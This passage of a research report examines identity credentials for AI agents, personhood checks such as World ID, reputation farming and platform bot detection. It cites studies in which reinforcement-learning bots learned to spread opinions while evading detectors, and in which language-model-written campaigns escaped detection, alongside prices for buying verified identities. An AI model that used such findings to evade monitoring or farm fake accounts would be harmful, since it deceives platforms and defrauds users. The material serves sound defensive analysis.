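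Accuracy matters most for the fifth claim, about software. Chan and colleagues suggest that the part of an ID that describes the system should change whenever the underlying model does, and that a customised version should link to the original. The supplier could then see that tallybot had a new model. But the supplier would have to trust the issuer, and a person who runs an agent on a private computer could name one model and use another. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of an ID for AI systems that do scientific research. Each record should list the base model, its version and the human operator. A public record makes these claims easy to read, but it doesn't prove which model wrote a paper.

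Zhang and colleagues' scheme, which binds an agent's code to a responsible user, would provide stronger evidence. They used a prototype to measure how much computation its proofs require, but left the full process of generating the evidence for later work. The software claim therefore has the weakest practical support of the five.

In the later paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an ID from the statements it contains. Someone might certify which tools an agent can use, how much human supervision it has, or whether it deletes sensitive information after a job. They argue that a certificate should include only what somebody can feasibly know. A promise that an agent will never break a safety rule would not qualify, because researchers can't yet give useful guarantees of that kind. Some certificates also go out of date as an agent keeps operating.

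### How far adoption has got

As of early December 2026, most of this work was still at the drafting stage. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved the general method for signing web messages as a proposed standard. The working group adopted the much newer version for agents on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). IETF drafts last no more than six months, so this one will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it or finishes the standard. Public implementations exist, and Cloudflare hosts a demonstration server.

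Another draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a standard "card" that lists an agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests. The agent supplies this information itself, so a site still has to decide whether to believe it. The draft *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) applies signatures to the programs within large computer systems, which need to recognise one another even when nobody is browsing a website.

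The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST plans to demonstrate identity methods for agents inside businesses, using commercially available technology, and to write a practical guide. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a conference talk on 10 November. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, as NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

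OpenID Connect is already widely used, but the agent and delegation tokens that South and colleagues describe are a proposed extension to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a study for the Australian government, still lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safety measures depend on.

Payment companies have their own schemes, which support different claims. *Provable Authority* summarises three of them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop authenticate an agent trying to buy from it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's approval in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises the checkout. A shop that recognises an agent through Visa's scheme may still want evidence that the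 customer approved the specific purchase, which Google's mandate provides. Researchers have proposed additions to Google's scheme to stop anyone from using one approval twice.

An ID is of little use until other people recognise it, so early adopters may see few benefits. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services could encourage adoption by limiting how quickly software without an ID can make requests.

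### A farmer with valid credentials

Suppose lensgarden's operator had run the shop through an AI agent with a credential for all five claims. The same agent signs every listing from January to October. A registered business operates it, the operator has authorised it, its permissions cover the sale of cameras, and it runs the software on its record. In October it lists twelve cameras that don't exist, and the buyers lose $10,800 even though all five claims are still true.

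The operator wrote the limits in the delegation token, so they don't protect the buyers. Such limits protect an honest principal from an agent's mistakes, or from an outsider who manipulates the agent, but a dishonest principal can authorise the fraud. A site that wants to protect buyers from the principal has to set its own limits, whatever permissions the agent has.

Credentials would still make some forms of reputation laundering harder. An impostor couldn't use lensgarden's name without its key, and if somebody had checked the business's identity, the buyers would have someone to pursue. But an honest holder can lend a credential to a dishonest user. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that holders may hesitate to do this because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation, but that risk may not deter someone who is paid enough. A holder can also keep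 the credential, use it to buy something and hand over the purchase, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues think such transfers would be difficult to track or prevent.

### Stolen keys, new owners and new models

Someone who steals an agent's key can also exploit its reputation, so a long, clean record makes the key more attractive to steal. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator's only remedy is to remove the stolen key from its published list. Each site keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its own copy of the list, which in the draft's example can take a day. If the bookkeeper removes tallybot's key at noon on Monday, a site that refreshed its copy at 11:55 may accept the thief's requests until 11:55 on Tuesday. Sites could refresh more often, but that would slow requests and put more load on the operator's server. If the server fails, sites have to keep using their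 existing copies, because otherwise a single outage would invalidate the operator's keys everywhere.

A user may also need to withdraw an agent's authority. South and colleagues' delegation tokens can include an expiry time or an address where services can check for cancellation. Cancellation is more complicated if several people have authorised the same agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. If the bookkeeper and her business partner had each authorised tallybot, it would keep running after she cancelled her own authorisation. This rule prevents one person from disrupting another's work, but the bookkeeper might wrongly believe that she had switched the agent off.

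A change of owner may leave no trace in the signatures. Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by the address where its keys appear, so that an operator can replace the keys without losing the agent's history. If the bookkeeper sells her business along with its domain, the new owner can publish new keys at the same address, and to the supplier's site this will look like a routine key change. Replacing tallybot's model would not affect the signatures. A site could therefore correctly verify that it was dealing with "the same agent" and then apply a record built up under a previous owner and a different model.

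### Who decides which issuers count

All these schemes depend on deciding whom to trust. South and colleagues' tokens work for any service that trusts the login provider, and Meunier and Major leave the treatment of each signed request to the site. A large bank can examine issuers itself, but a hobby forum will probably rely on somebody else's list. A site may also let a company that filters its traffic check the signatures. If many sites used the same company and accepted its default settings, that company could in practice decide which agents can use much of the web.

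People who run their own agents have the most to lose from such decisions. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that a service requiring IDs could shut these users out or force them to use a large provider. The paper suggests a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which supplies websites with security certificates. But if anyone could get an ID this way, a reputation farmer could collect thousands. The IDs would help sites recognise returning agents but would not show that different agents had different owners.

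A stricter issuer could refuse some applicants, but it might not check them properly. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often did not carry out the checks it claimed to. A 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A seal that is easy to get is most valuable to businesses that have trouble winning trust in other ways, and reputation farmers have the same trouble. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they check applicants.

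## Should every agent be traceable to a verified person or company?

One proposed remedy for farmers who collect many IDs is to make every agent traceable to a principal, meaning a person or company whose existence somebody has checked.

Traceability would let a site treat fifteen agents that recommend lensgarden as one interested party if they all lead back to its operator. Reid and colleagues describe controls of this kind, in which a system disregards endorsements that resolve to one principal and nobody holds more than one root credential. A ban would also apply to the principal instead of a disposable name, so lensgarden's operator could not open a new shop in November. Friedman and Resnick had the same aim when they proposed giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community.

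A site that wants a meaningful count has to count the people and companies behind the agents rather than the agents themselves, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that no current standard guarantees that agents are distinct entities.

### Three ways to trace an agent

| Design | What the site learns | What the checker or issuer learns | Who can find the principal after a fraud |
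|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity check | A name and document details, or only that the person passed | Name, documents, often a photo of the face, and sometimes which site asked | The checker, and usually the police |
| Company registration | The company's name and registered details | Whatever the registry requires of owners or directors | Anyone, if the register is accurate |
| Personhood credential | That a real person who is new to the site stands behind the agent | That the person enrolled, but not where they use the credential | Nobody, by design |

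Legal identity checks give victims someone to pursue, but they collect much more than a site needs to count people. They also concentrate data. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a finding that one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify visitors in US states with mandates, and often requires a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

Company registration suits a business such as the bookkeeper's. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents act through legal entities called "A-corps". A bank would check an agent's signature against a public registry of keys. This might take 100 to 300 milliseconds, whereas confirming that a human speaks for a company can require phone calls and notarised documents. This infrastructure does not exist yet. Registration is also a poor way to count principals, since one person can own several companies.

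### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Their design relies on two things they judged AI systems unable to do: pass as a person offline and break strong cryptography. If the bookkeeper wanted to use one for tallybot, the process would go like this:

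1. **Enrolment.** She applies to an issuer, perhaps a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer asks for evidence that depends on a meeting in the physical world. A passport would do, because its holder must once have gone through the in-person steps to get it.
2. **One credential per person.** The issuer checks that she has not already received a credential from it, gives her one and stores as little about her as it can. She has to renew the credential or prove her identity again from time to time, so that a thief or buyer can't use it forever.
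3. **Proof.** When tallybot registers with a supplier, her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential and has not yet used it on this site.
4. **A separate pseudonym for each site.** The supplier sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she uses the credential there, so she can't register twice as two people. Her bank sees a different pseudonym. The supplier, the bank and the issuer can't match the two through the credential, even if they pool their records.

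She can then authorise tallybot with a signed delegation. If she runs a second agent on the supplier's site, the supplier can see that both belong to the same person without learning her name. Adler and colleagues suggest that this would expose a seller on an auction site who uses several agents to bid up the price of one item.

The same privacy protects a cheat who moves to another site. A photography site could permanently ban lensgarden's operator, but the operator would appear on a second photography site under a different pseudonym with no bad record.

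Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers, so that no single body decides who can take part online. A person could then hold one credential from each issuer. They consider this a reasonable compromise between one credential for life, which gives the issuer too much power, and an unlimited supply, which would restrain nobody.

Porcelli works out a more private version for the European Union, whose member states have to offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet would prove to one issuer that it holds a state identity document. The issuer would then sign k single-use tokens without seeing them, and a site would accept one token per session. If a site accepts several issuers, the number of visitors one person can pretend to be in each period is at most:

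k₁ + k₂ + …

If two issuers each sign five tokens per person, one person can get at most ten, provided the issuers are honest and each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer. The current wallet design lets a user delete a pseudonym and create another, so for now a person could come back for five more tokens. Even if the design limits how many tokens each person gets, it can't support a reputation system, because the tokens give the site no lasting pseudonym that would let it ban the person behind a bad session or keep a record of a good one.

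### World and its agent tools

The best-known working system is World, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that first developed it. (*Personhood credentials* was co-written by several people who worked at OpenAI, but it endorses no particular system.) A device called an Orb scans users' eyes so that each person can verify only once. Users can then prove to other services, through their phones, that they are unique people.

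Porcelli reports that World had nearly 6 million verified accounts in July 2024 and says it now has about 18 million verified people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. In July the World Foundation raised $52.5 million, partly to bring the technology to AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). By October people in more than 150 countries could download the World ID app, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human.

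World links verified people to agents through AgentKit, which it launched as a test version for developers. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person can delegate a World ID to an agent, and that the tool works with the payment system x402. One person can authorise several agents. A site can then set limits per human, such as five free-trial requests or one reservation for an event (BlockEden.xyz, 2026). Unchained reported that World later opened the tool to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. In October, World announced tools for banks that include agent verification, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

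A site that required World's proof today would turn away most honest agents, because few of the millions of people who have set up Muse are likely to have visited an Orb.

Regulators objected early to the collection of iris data. *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency* (Sun and Chia, 2024) reports that Hong Kong's authorities raided six Orb operators in January 2024 and in May ordered Worldcoin to stop operating there. India, Kenya, Spain and Portugal had reportedly clamped down too. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have since lifted restrictions. Tools for Humanity told Sun and Chia that the Orb deletes face and iris scans after verification and that the company stores them only if the user agrees. The Conversation pointed out in 2023 that users have to take the company's word for this.

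### What would 2,000 people cost?

If a site lets each verified person vouch for five agents, a farmer who wants 10,000 fake agents needs 2,000 people. The farmer can pay real people to enrol and hand over their credentials, without deceiving the issuer.

In 2023 the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that buyers could get iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30, according to Gizmodo. Biometric Update cautioned that nobody had shown the scans were genuine or had worked. Worldcoin replied that people were selling verified World IDs, which they had signed up for and delivered to someone else's app. It acknowledged "a few hundred instances" to The Block and changed its sign-up process.

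The following year, Sun and Chia found migrant workers queueing at an Orb in Singapore, directed by a recruiter. One worker said they each received about $45, apparently in Singapore dollars, for handing over their accounts and tokens. In August 2024 the Singapore Police Force (2024) arrested five people over a suspected trade in Worldcoin accounts and seized more than 200 phones. Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity told DL News that they were not under investigation and had no connection with the suspects.

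For comparison, *The Ghost Trilemma* (2023), a survey of identity checks, gives $200 as the price of a fake identity document. The table applies these prices, and the Cambridge team's average price for verifying a Meta account by phone, to the farmer's 10,000 agents.

| What the farmer buys | Price each | Needed for 10,000 agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, one per account | $0.08 | 10,000 | $800 |
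| World ID, 2023 report | $30 | 2,000 | $60,000 |
| World ID, Singapore 2024 | about US$34 | 2,000 | about $68,000 |
| Fake identity document | $200 | 2,000 | $400,000 |

On these figures, an army of agents costs about 75 times as much with the personhood check as with a phone check. That would deter many spammers, but probably not a government or a large fraud ring.

The prices paid for World accounts are weak evidence of what a credential itself costs, because the buyers also got the account's cryptocurrency. The *Straits Times* reporter who enrolled was offered tokens worth about US$150, though migrant workers said their offers were below $100. A recruiter who paid $45 may have profited from the tokens and got the identity for nothing. But a reputation farmer who wants 2,000 people at once might have to pay more, and would face a greater risk of one of them talking to the police.

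Account rental became widespread on Idena, a small network that made its members prove they were human in tests that everybody took at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that most of the network's hidden groups of accounts were run by "puppeteers", who at best paid participants for periodically proving that they were unique. It also found that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Idena had only several thousand members, and its rewards gave people a reason to rent accounts, which a discussion forum might not do. Even so, real humans took the tests, as the designers intended, and a few people still ended up controlling many of the accounts.

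An attacker who can verify identities one at a time can collect many of them. Douceur made this point about computers, and *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) makes it about people. Testing everyone at once stops one person from posing as two, but it doesn't stop someone from hiring a second person and controlling the identity that person obtains.

Private pseudonyms lower the farmer's cost per agent. Sites can't compare the pseudonyms, so the same 2,000 people can vouch for 10,000 agents on each of fifty sites. At $30 per person, those half a million agents would cost 12 cents each, not far above the price of a phone check. Accepting more issuers also weakens the cap. If a site accepts three, each person can vouch for fifteen agents there, and the farmer needs only 667 people for 10,000 agents.

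Bans push the cost back up because the farmer has to recruit someone new for each person banned, whereas a replacement phone number costs a few cents. If a site bans 30% of the farmer's people each month, the farmer needs 600 replacements, which cost $18,000 at $30 each, and will eventually run short of willing sellers. A cap therefore works best on a site that is already good at finding farmed accounts.

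The price also depends on the seller's risk. In Porcelli's design, nobody can link a rented token to the person who rented it out, so renting one out is nearly safe. The police may investigate someone who sells an account under their own name. The most private credentials are therefore probably the cheapest to rent. Tying accounts to legal identities does not end the trade, however. The Singapore Police Force (2025) arrested 38 people for allegedly selling or renting out their payment accounts, cards and login details to criminal syndicates.

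### Privacy, exclusion and power

The most common objection to traceability is that it threatens anonymous speech. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, whose *Science* article warned of AI swarms, accept that real-name policies may deter bots but say that they endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people post anonymously after verification, which is what a personhood credential allows. This is a good alternative to requiring legal names, but it doesn't fully protect anonymity, because websites can still track a visitor's browser and network address. A state that runs an issuer would also know who holds a credential and how often they renew it, though not where they use it. Even if the cryptography works, people who fear surveillance may stop posting, and readers may start to dismiss anyone who declines to verify.

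Some people could not get verified. About 850 million have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. World doesn't require documents, but its users need a phone and an Orb nearby. Supporters reply that different issuers can serve different people, and that a personhood credential might be easier to get than the official digital identity that 3.3 billion people lack. The new credentials would help only if people could get them before sites began to require them.

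Having several issuers also limits each one's power to exclude people or favour particular services, but each additional issuer a site accepts lets one person run more agents.

Theft and coercion create a similar conflict. A credential that its owner can quickly cancel and replace is of little use to a thief, but an issuer that replaces credentials too readily may end up giving one person several. Victims may also hand over access without realising it. The Singapore Police Force investigated one 55-year-old woman who had opened a payment account on the instructions of scammers posing as a love interest. She had lost about $300,000.

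The hardest objection is that a government can issue identities to its own operators, and no cryptography prevents it. If each person could hold at most five accounts, the Internet Research Agency would have needed only 768 people for its 3,836 Twitter accounts. Porcelli proposes removing dishonest issuers from the list that sites accept, but removing a whole country's issuer would shut out its honest citizens. A private issuer would not solve the problem either, because a government can send its own staff to enrol. Adler and colleagues warn that a government can also withhold credentials from its critics.

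### What a verified principal does not show

Adler and colleagues accept that a verified person could let an agent run a romance scam from a dating profile, but argue that one profile does less damage than hundreds. Limiting each person to one profile is a fair defence against crowds of fake people, but lensgarden was a single seller. A personhood credential would not have helped its buyers recover their money, because it would not have identified the seller for them to sue.

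The cap of five agents per principal would also stop an honest company from openly running thousands of agents under its own name to answer customers' questions. Exempting registered companies would give farmers a reason to register one.

### Traceability only for risky actions

A middle position is to ask for traceability only when an action could do serious harm. Relatedly, Adler and colleagues think credentials are less likely to exclude people if they unlock additional parts of a service rather than being required for basic use.

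The proof a site requires should depend on the harm an agent could do. An agent that reads a public page or compares prices needs none. Votes, ratings and endorsements are harmless one at a time but mislead people when one principal supplies hundreds. A personhood credential suits these because it lets the site count people without identifying them. For an action that can do great damage by itself, such as taking large payments, a site has more reason to ask for a legal identity or a registered company that victims can pursue.

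Under such a rule, lensgarden could have sold lens caps under a pseudonym all summer, but the site would have asked for the operator's legal identity before the first $900 camera went on sale. The operator could have hired someone to provide a name, but the police would have come for that person, who would probably have wanted much more than $30. The site would also have to apply the threshold to a seller's total sales, because otherwise the operator could list many nonexistent lenses at prices just below it.

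This approach leaves most pseudonymous activity alone and is easier to justify than a rule for every agent. It works less well where people who do risky work have good reasons to stay anonymous. A volunteer who maintains a privacy tool under a pseudonym may refuse to show a passport before publishing a release, while a government that wanted to insert a backdoor could give its operator a genuine passport.

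## How do platforms find farmed accounts, and what do they ask of honest bots?

Most large platforms let people open accounts without a verified principal, after a light check such as a code sent to a phone. They look for farmed accounts afterwards, and they set rules for bots that operate openly. These two jobs affect each other because an honest agent can look a lot like a farmed account.

### What gives a farmed account away

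Investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence, since each has innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Does it work on an account that has posted nothing? | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts share a device, address or payment card | Yes, from sign-up and login records | A family, a library or a company that hosts agents |
| Many accounts appear at once | Yes | A news event that makes people join |
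| Accounts act at the same moments | No, unless they log in or follow others together | Fans watching the same match |
| Accounts have unusual connections | Only if they have followed or befriended someone | A small, close community |
| An account suddenly changes its name or subject | A new name shows, but a new subject doesn't | A sale, a rebranding or a new hobby |
| Accounts use similar text | Only in names and profiles | A shared template or news source |

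Shared devices helped expose the gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. Meta found that a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of the accounts. The profiles claimed to be in many countries, but the core of the network led back to people in Nigeria. Payments can also look odd. The Burke Institute, supposedly an Israeli think tank, aimed mainly at French readers but paid for some of its advertisements in Guatemalan quetzales. Meta does not say whether the currency helped investigators find the operation.

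Dormant accounts leave much less evidence, so Meta had to rely partly on impossible names to catch the 575,000 in Pakistan. The evidence improves once somebody uses the accounts, as when the Russian operators renamed all their Hungarian Pages at once. But by then a site may have little time to act before the harm begins.

Some leads come from outside the platform. An American centre that investigates fraud against older people gave Meta email addresses linked to fraud, which led to more than 2,000 accounts run mainly from Ghana and Nigeria. The accounts' activity on Meta's services was mostly preparation, so the company might not have recognised it as fraud without the tip.

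Several of these methods can also flag honest agents. A company that hosts agents for 10,000 customers may run them on the same servers with the same browser, and many of the agents may start work at nine in the morning. When a customer connects an agent to an account they have used by hand for ten years, the account's pattern of activity may change overnight, much as it would if the customer had sold the account.

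### Bursts of new accounts

Bellutta and Carley (2023), in *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis*, tested whether accounts created in bursts later behave differently from others. They collected 541 million tweets connected with the 2020 US elections and counted how many of the 21 million Twitter accounts that posted them were created on each day of the previous ten years.

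A day counted as a burst if it had many more new accounts than the weeks around it. The method averages 54 days, 27 on each side. It leaves out the day itself and the three days before and after, so that a burst lasting several days doesn't raise its own threshold. If the average is m and p is a sensitivity setting between 0 and 1, the threshold is:

54m(p^(−1/54) − 1)

At the middle setting, p = 0.30, a day counts as a burst if it has at least about 22% more new accounts than usual. The strictest setting requires about 40% more and the loosest about 6%. There were 51 bursts at the strictest setting, 112 at the middle and 669 at the loosest.

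At the middle setting, accounts created on burst days were more alike in their contacts and hashtags, and agreed more about postal voting and masks. A classifier flagged 15.2% of accounts created on an average day as bots, and the share was 1.6 percentage points higher on burst days. The share that had posted a link to an unreliable site averaged 2.4% and was 0.4 points higher on burst days.

Bellutta and Carley express most of their effects in standard deviations, which can make them sound larger than they are. Disagreement about postal voting was 1.42 standard deviations lower for burst days, but this measure hardly varied from day to day, so the drop on its own scale was 0.009, from an average of 0.283. A creation date is therefore a weak clue about any one account. Even on a burst day, roughly five in six accounts did not look like bots.

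Real events also cause bursts. Ten of the 51 largest came in the days after the American elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. A small farm can also be too small to notice in the daily total. On 24 April 2020, which was not a burst day, more than 16,000 of the accounts in the data joined Twitter. If the Internet Research Agency had opened all 514 of its May 2014 accounts on a day like that, they would have raised the total by about 3%.

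The study covers only accounts that later tweeted about the election, so it can't show what happened to those that stayed dormant. A platform has the full registration records and could look for narrower bursts, for example among accounts that share a network. Bellutta and Carley say that accounts shouldn't be suspended because of bursts alone, since that would catch too many genuine users. In *Account Creation Bursts Suggest Influence Campaign Coordination*, Bellutta (2023) suggests that platforms recommend suspicious accounts less often while gathering better evidence. This is milder than suspension, but an honest person who joined the day after an election might lose part of their audience and never learn why.

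### Tests on accounts run by language models

Language models make text a less reliable sign of automation, so researchers have asked how well other evidence can replace it. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, used 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled by hand, 43% of them as bots. One classifier was given the text of each account's profile and a single post. Another was given only the account's history, such as its age, follower count and how much of the profile the owner had filled in.

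| Evidence used | Bots missed | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 32% | 13% |
| Account history | 12% | 3% |
| Both | 10% | 2% |

Katyal then altered the bots' posts to match human ones in superficial features such as the number of links and hashtags. The text classifier got worse, but the history classifier's results could not change because its input did not include the posts.

The advantage of history is probably smaller on a site today. The data are from 2017 and 2018, and no language model wrote any of the altered posts. The human accounts were also unusual, since about 46% had Twitter's verification badge and their average age was 6.6 years, compared with 3.9 for the bots. An honest newcomer with few followers would look more like the bots.

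Katyal acknowledges that accounts built up slowly or bought would defeat this method. Older accounts are also cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a seller offering new Reddit accounts for about 9 cents and accounts registered in 2022 for about 56 cents. Katyal suggests looking for breaks in an account's activity, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political posts, but did not test this.

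In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much better results on accounts run by language models, with 98.46% accuracy on one public dataset and 97.50% on another. Their detector combines profile details, posts and the scores of two programs that estimate whether AI wrote the posts. It also lists each account's original posts, replies and reposts in order, recording only the type of each action, and compresses the list like a computer file. Repetitive sequences compress differently from varied ones, which can reveal automation.

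These scores may not carry over to a real platform. In the first dataset, the bots were real Twitter accounts, but the human accounts came from several older collections, so a detector could score well by learning to tell the collections apart. The second dataset was simulated. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, warns that detectors can learn the peculiarities of a dataset, such as clusters of accounts that repost one another, without learning how bots behave in general.

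*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how far detectors' performance can fall on unfamiliar bots. The data came from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 recruited people, 86 of whom took an active part. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions without setting off a detector. One ready-made detector flagged every account. One of the better ones found 60% of the bots, and 56% of the accounts it flagged were bots.

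The participants did poorly too. Thirty-eight of the 80 bots went unreported. When La Gatta and colleagues pooled the reports, giving more weight to participants who had turned out to be accurate, 67% of the flagged accounts were bots. A site could weight reports this way only by checking its users' past reports. The detectors improved considerably after training on the experiment's own bots, and combining them with human reports worked best. On a real platform, somebody would first have to identify some of the bots to train on.

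The detector that flagged every account was right 51% of the time, so about half the accounts in that comparison were bots. Bots are rarer on most real sites, so a larger share of the accounts the same detectors flagged there would be false alarms.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested whether detectors could find campaigns written by a language model. They added 5 to 20 invented channels to data from up to 195 real Telegram channels. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns that left that trace. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, found the most active campaigns almost perfectly. On the hardest campaign, catching 80% of the fake channels meant also flagging about 17% of the honest ones. With ten fake channels among 195 honest ones, that would mean about 32 false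 alarms for eight correct ones.

The rate of false alarms differed widely between groups. In that hardest test, the detector flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording instead of meaning flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels in a test set during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Some of the groups were small (there were eight Israeli channels), so the exact rates are unreliable. The false alarms probably occurred because channels that relay the same sources resemble one another even without secret coordination.

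Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the detectors in a simulated Telegram where one language model wrote every channel's posts, and every detector failed. Honest simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels do, by the meaning detector's score, so the campaign did not stand out. The simulation exaggerates the problem because its channels shared a model and a news feed. But honest accounts on a real platform could also become more alike as more users let similar agents write for them.

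### How good is the evidence that behavioural detection works?

Meta wrote in August 2026 that behavioural detection still works against influence operations that use AI. Its main evidence is the networks in its second-half report, which all used AI but were detectable in other ways. Meta found one Iranian network even though its operators had worked hard to keep the accounts technically separate. This is good evidence that convincing AI text doesn't protect a network from other methods of detection.

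The nine case studies cover only networks Meta caught, so they can't show how many it missed. Some of the fraud cases also show the limits of looking at behaviour. Besides the dormant accounts, there was a network of fake animal charities whose distressing videos spread on their own, so it produced few of the follows and messages that enforcement usually relies on.

A better test needs someone outside the detection team who knows which accounts are fake. The NATO-affiliated researchers knew because they had bought engagement from the accounts, and they found that platforms removed about half of them within five weeks. Reddit had removed a similar share in an older case. In 2018 it banned 944 accounts that it tied to the Internet Research Agency, of which 282 had earned any karma, the site's score for popular posts and comments. According to Novaknown, routine moderation had removed 145 of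 those 282 before the investigation began. It had missed the other 137, or nearly half, not counting any accounts Reddit never found.

Meta offers one figure that isn't a count of its own detections, a drop of more than 80% in user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities. It attributes the drop partly to its detection systems. However, scammers increasingly posed as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers instead, whom victims find harder to check, so some of the fraud may have shifted to those identities.

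### Why most alarms can be false

When farmed accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a site has a million accounts, and its detector catches 90% of farmed accounts but wrongly flags 1% of people and 20% of honest agents. The rate is higher for honest agents because they share servers, act quickly and repeat themselves.

| Type of account | Number | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
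|---|---|---|---|
| People | 940,000 | 1% | 9,400 |
| Honest agents | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Farmed accounts | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 28,400 |

Only about 32% of the detector's flags are correct. Honest agents are the largest group flagged, although they make up 5% of accounts. If the site banned every flagged account, it would ban more than two innocent accounts for each farmed one. If the number of honest agents doubled and nothing else changed, only 23% of the flags would be correct.

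A second check can make the flags much more accurate. Suppose human reviewers clear 90% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clear 10% of the farmed ones. That leaves 8,100 farmed accounts and 1,940 innocent ones, so 81% of the remaining flags are correct. But the site has to pay people to review 28,400 accounts, and the gain depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the detector. If both count fast posting against an account, honest agents that post quickly will fail both checks.

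Honest agents could also help by declaring that they are automated. If 40,000 of the 50,000 did so and the site checked them separately, the detector would flag 2,000 honest agents instead of 10,000, and 44% of its flags would be right. Farmers could make the same declaration, so the site would still have to watch the declared accounts.

### What four platforms ask

On 25 March 2026, Reddit began asking the owners of suspicious accounts to prove that a person was behind each one. According to Novaknown, Reddit identifies these accounts by their activity or technical signals such as posting speed. Owners can respond with a passkey (a login credential stored on a device), Face ID or World ID, or with a government document where the law requires one. Reddit labels self-declared bots and lets people use AI to write their posts.

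This spares most people a check, but it can't catch a farmed account that the detector misses. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was to confirm that "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is." Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts would have passed, because a researcher was behind each of them. Lensgarden's operator could have passed for the same reason. A passkey or a phone face scan also doesn't show that the person has only one account, which a personhood credential is meant to do.

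TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) reports that Instagram is replacing its "AI creator" label with a plainer one, "AI-generated profile". The label is optional, but if Instagram detects an AI persona without it, it stops recommending the account's posts to people who don't already follow the account. The rule applies only to profiles that feature an AI-generated person. It therefore covers an invented fashion model whose captions are all written by a human, but not an account that uses software to write captions for real photographs of camera filters.

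X, then called Twitter, introduced a label in 2022 that marks an account as automated and names the account of whoever runs it. Readers can then complain to the operator, who may be using a pseudonym. X also removes undeclared bots. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how in July the company posted updates for 24 hours on its campaign against AI-generated spam. According to Novaknown, X's suspensions in October included over 13,000 accounts from networks linked to Russia, China and Iran. As with Meta's figures, this total doesn't show how many such accounts remain.

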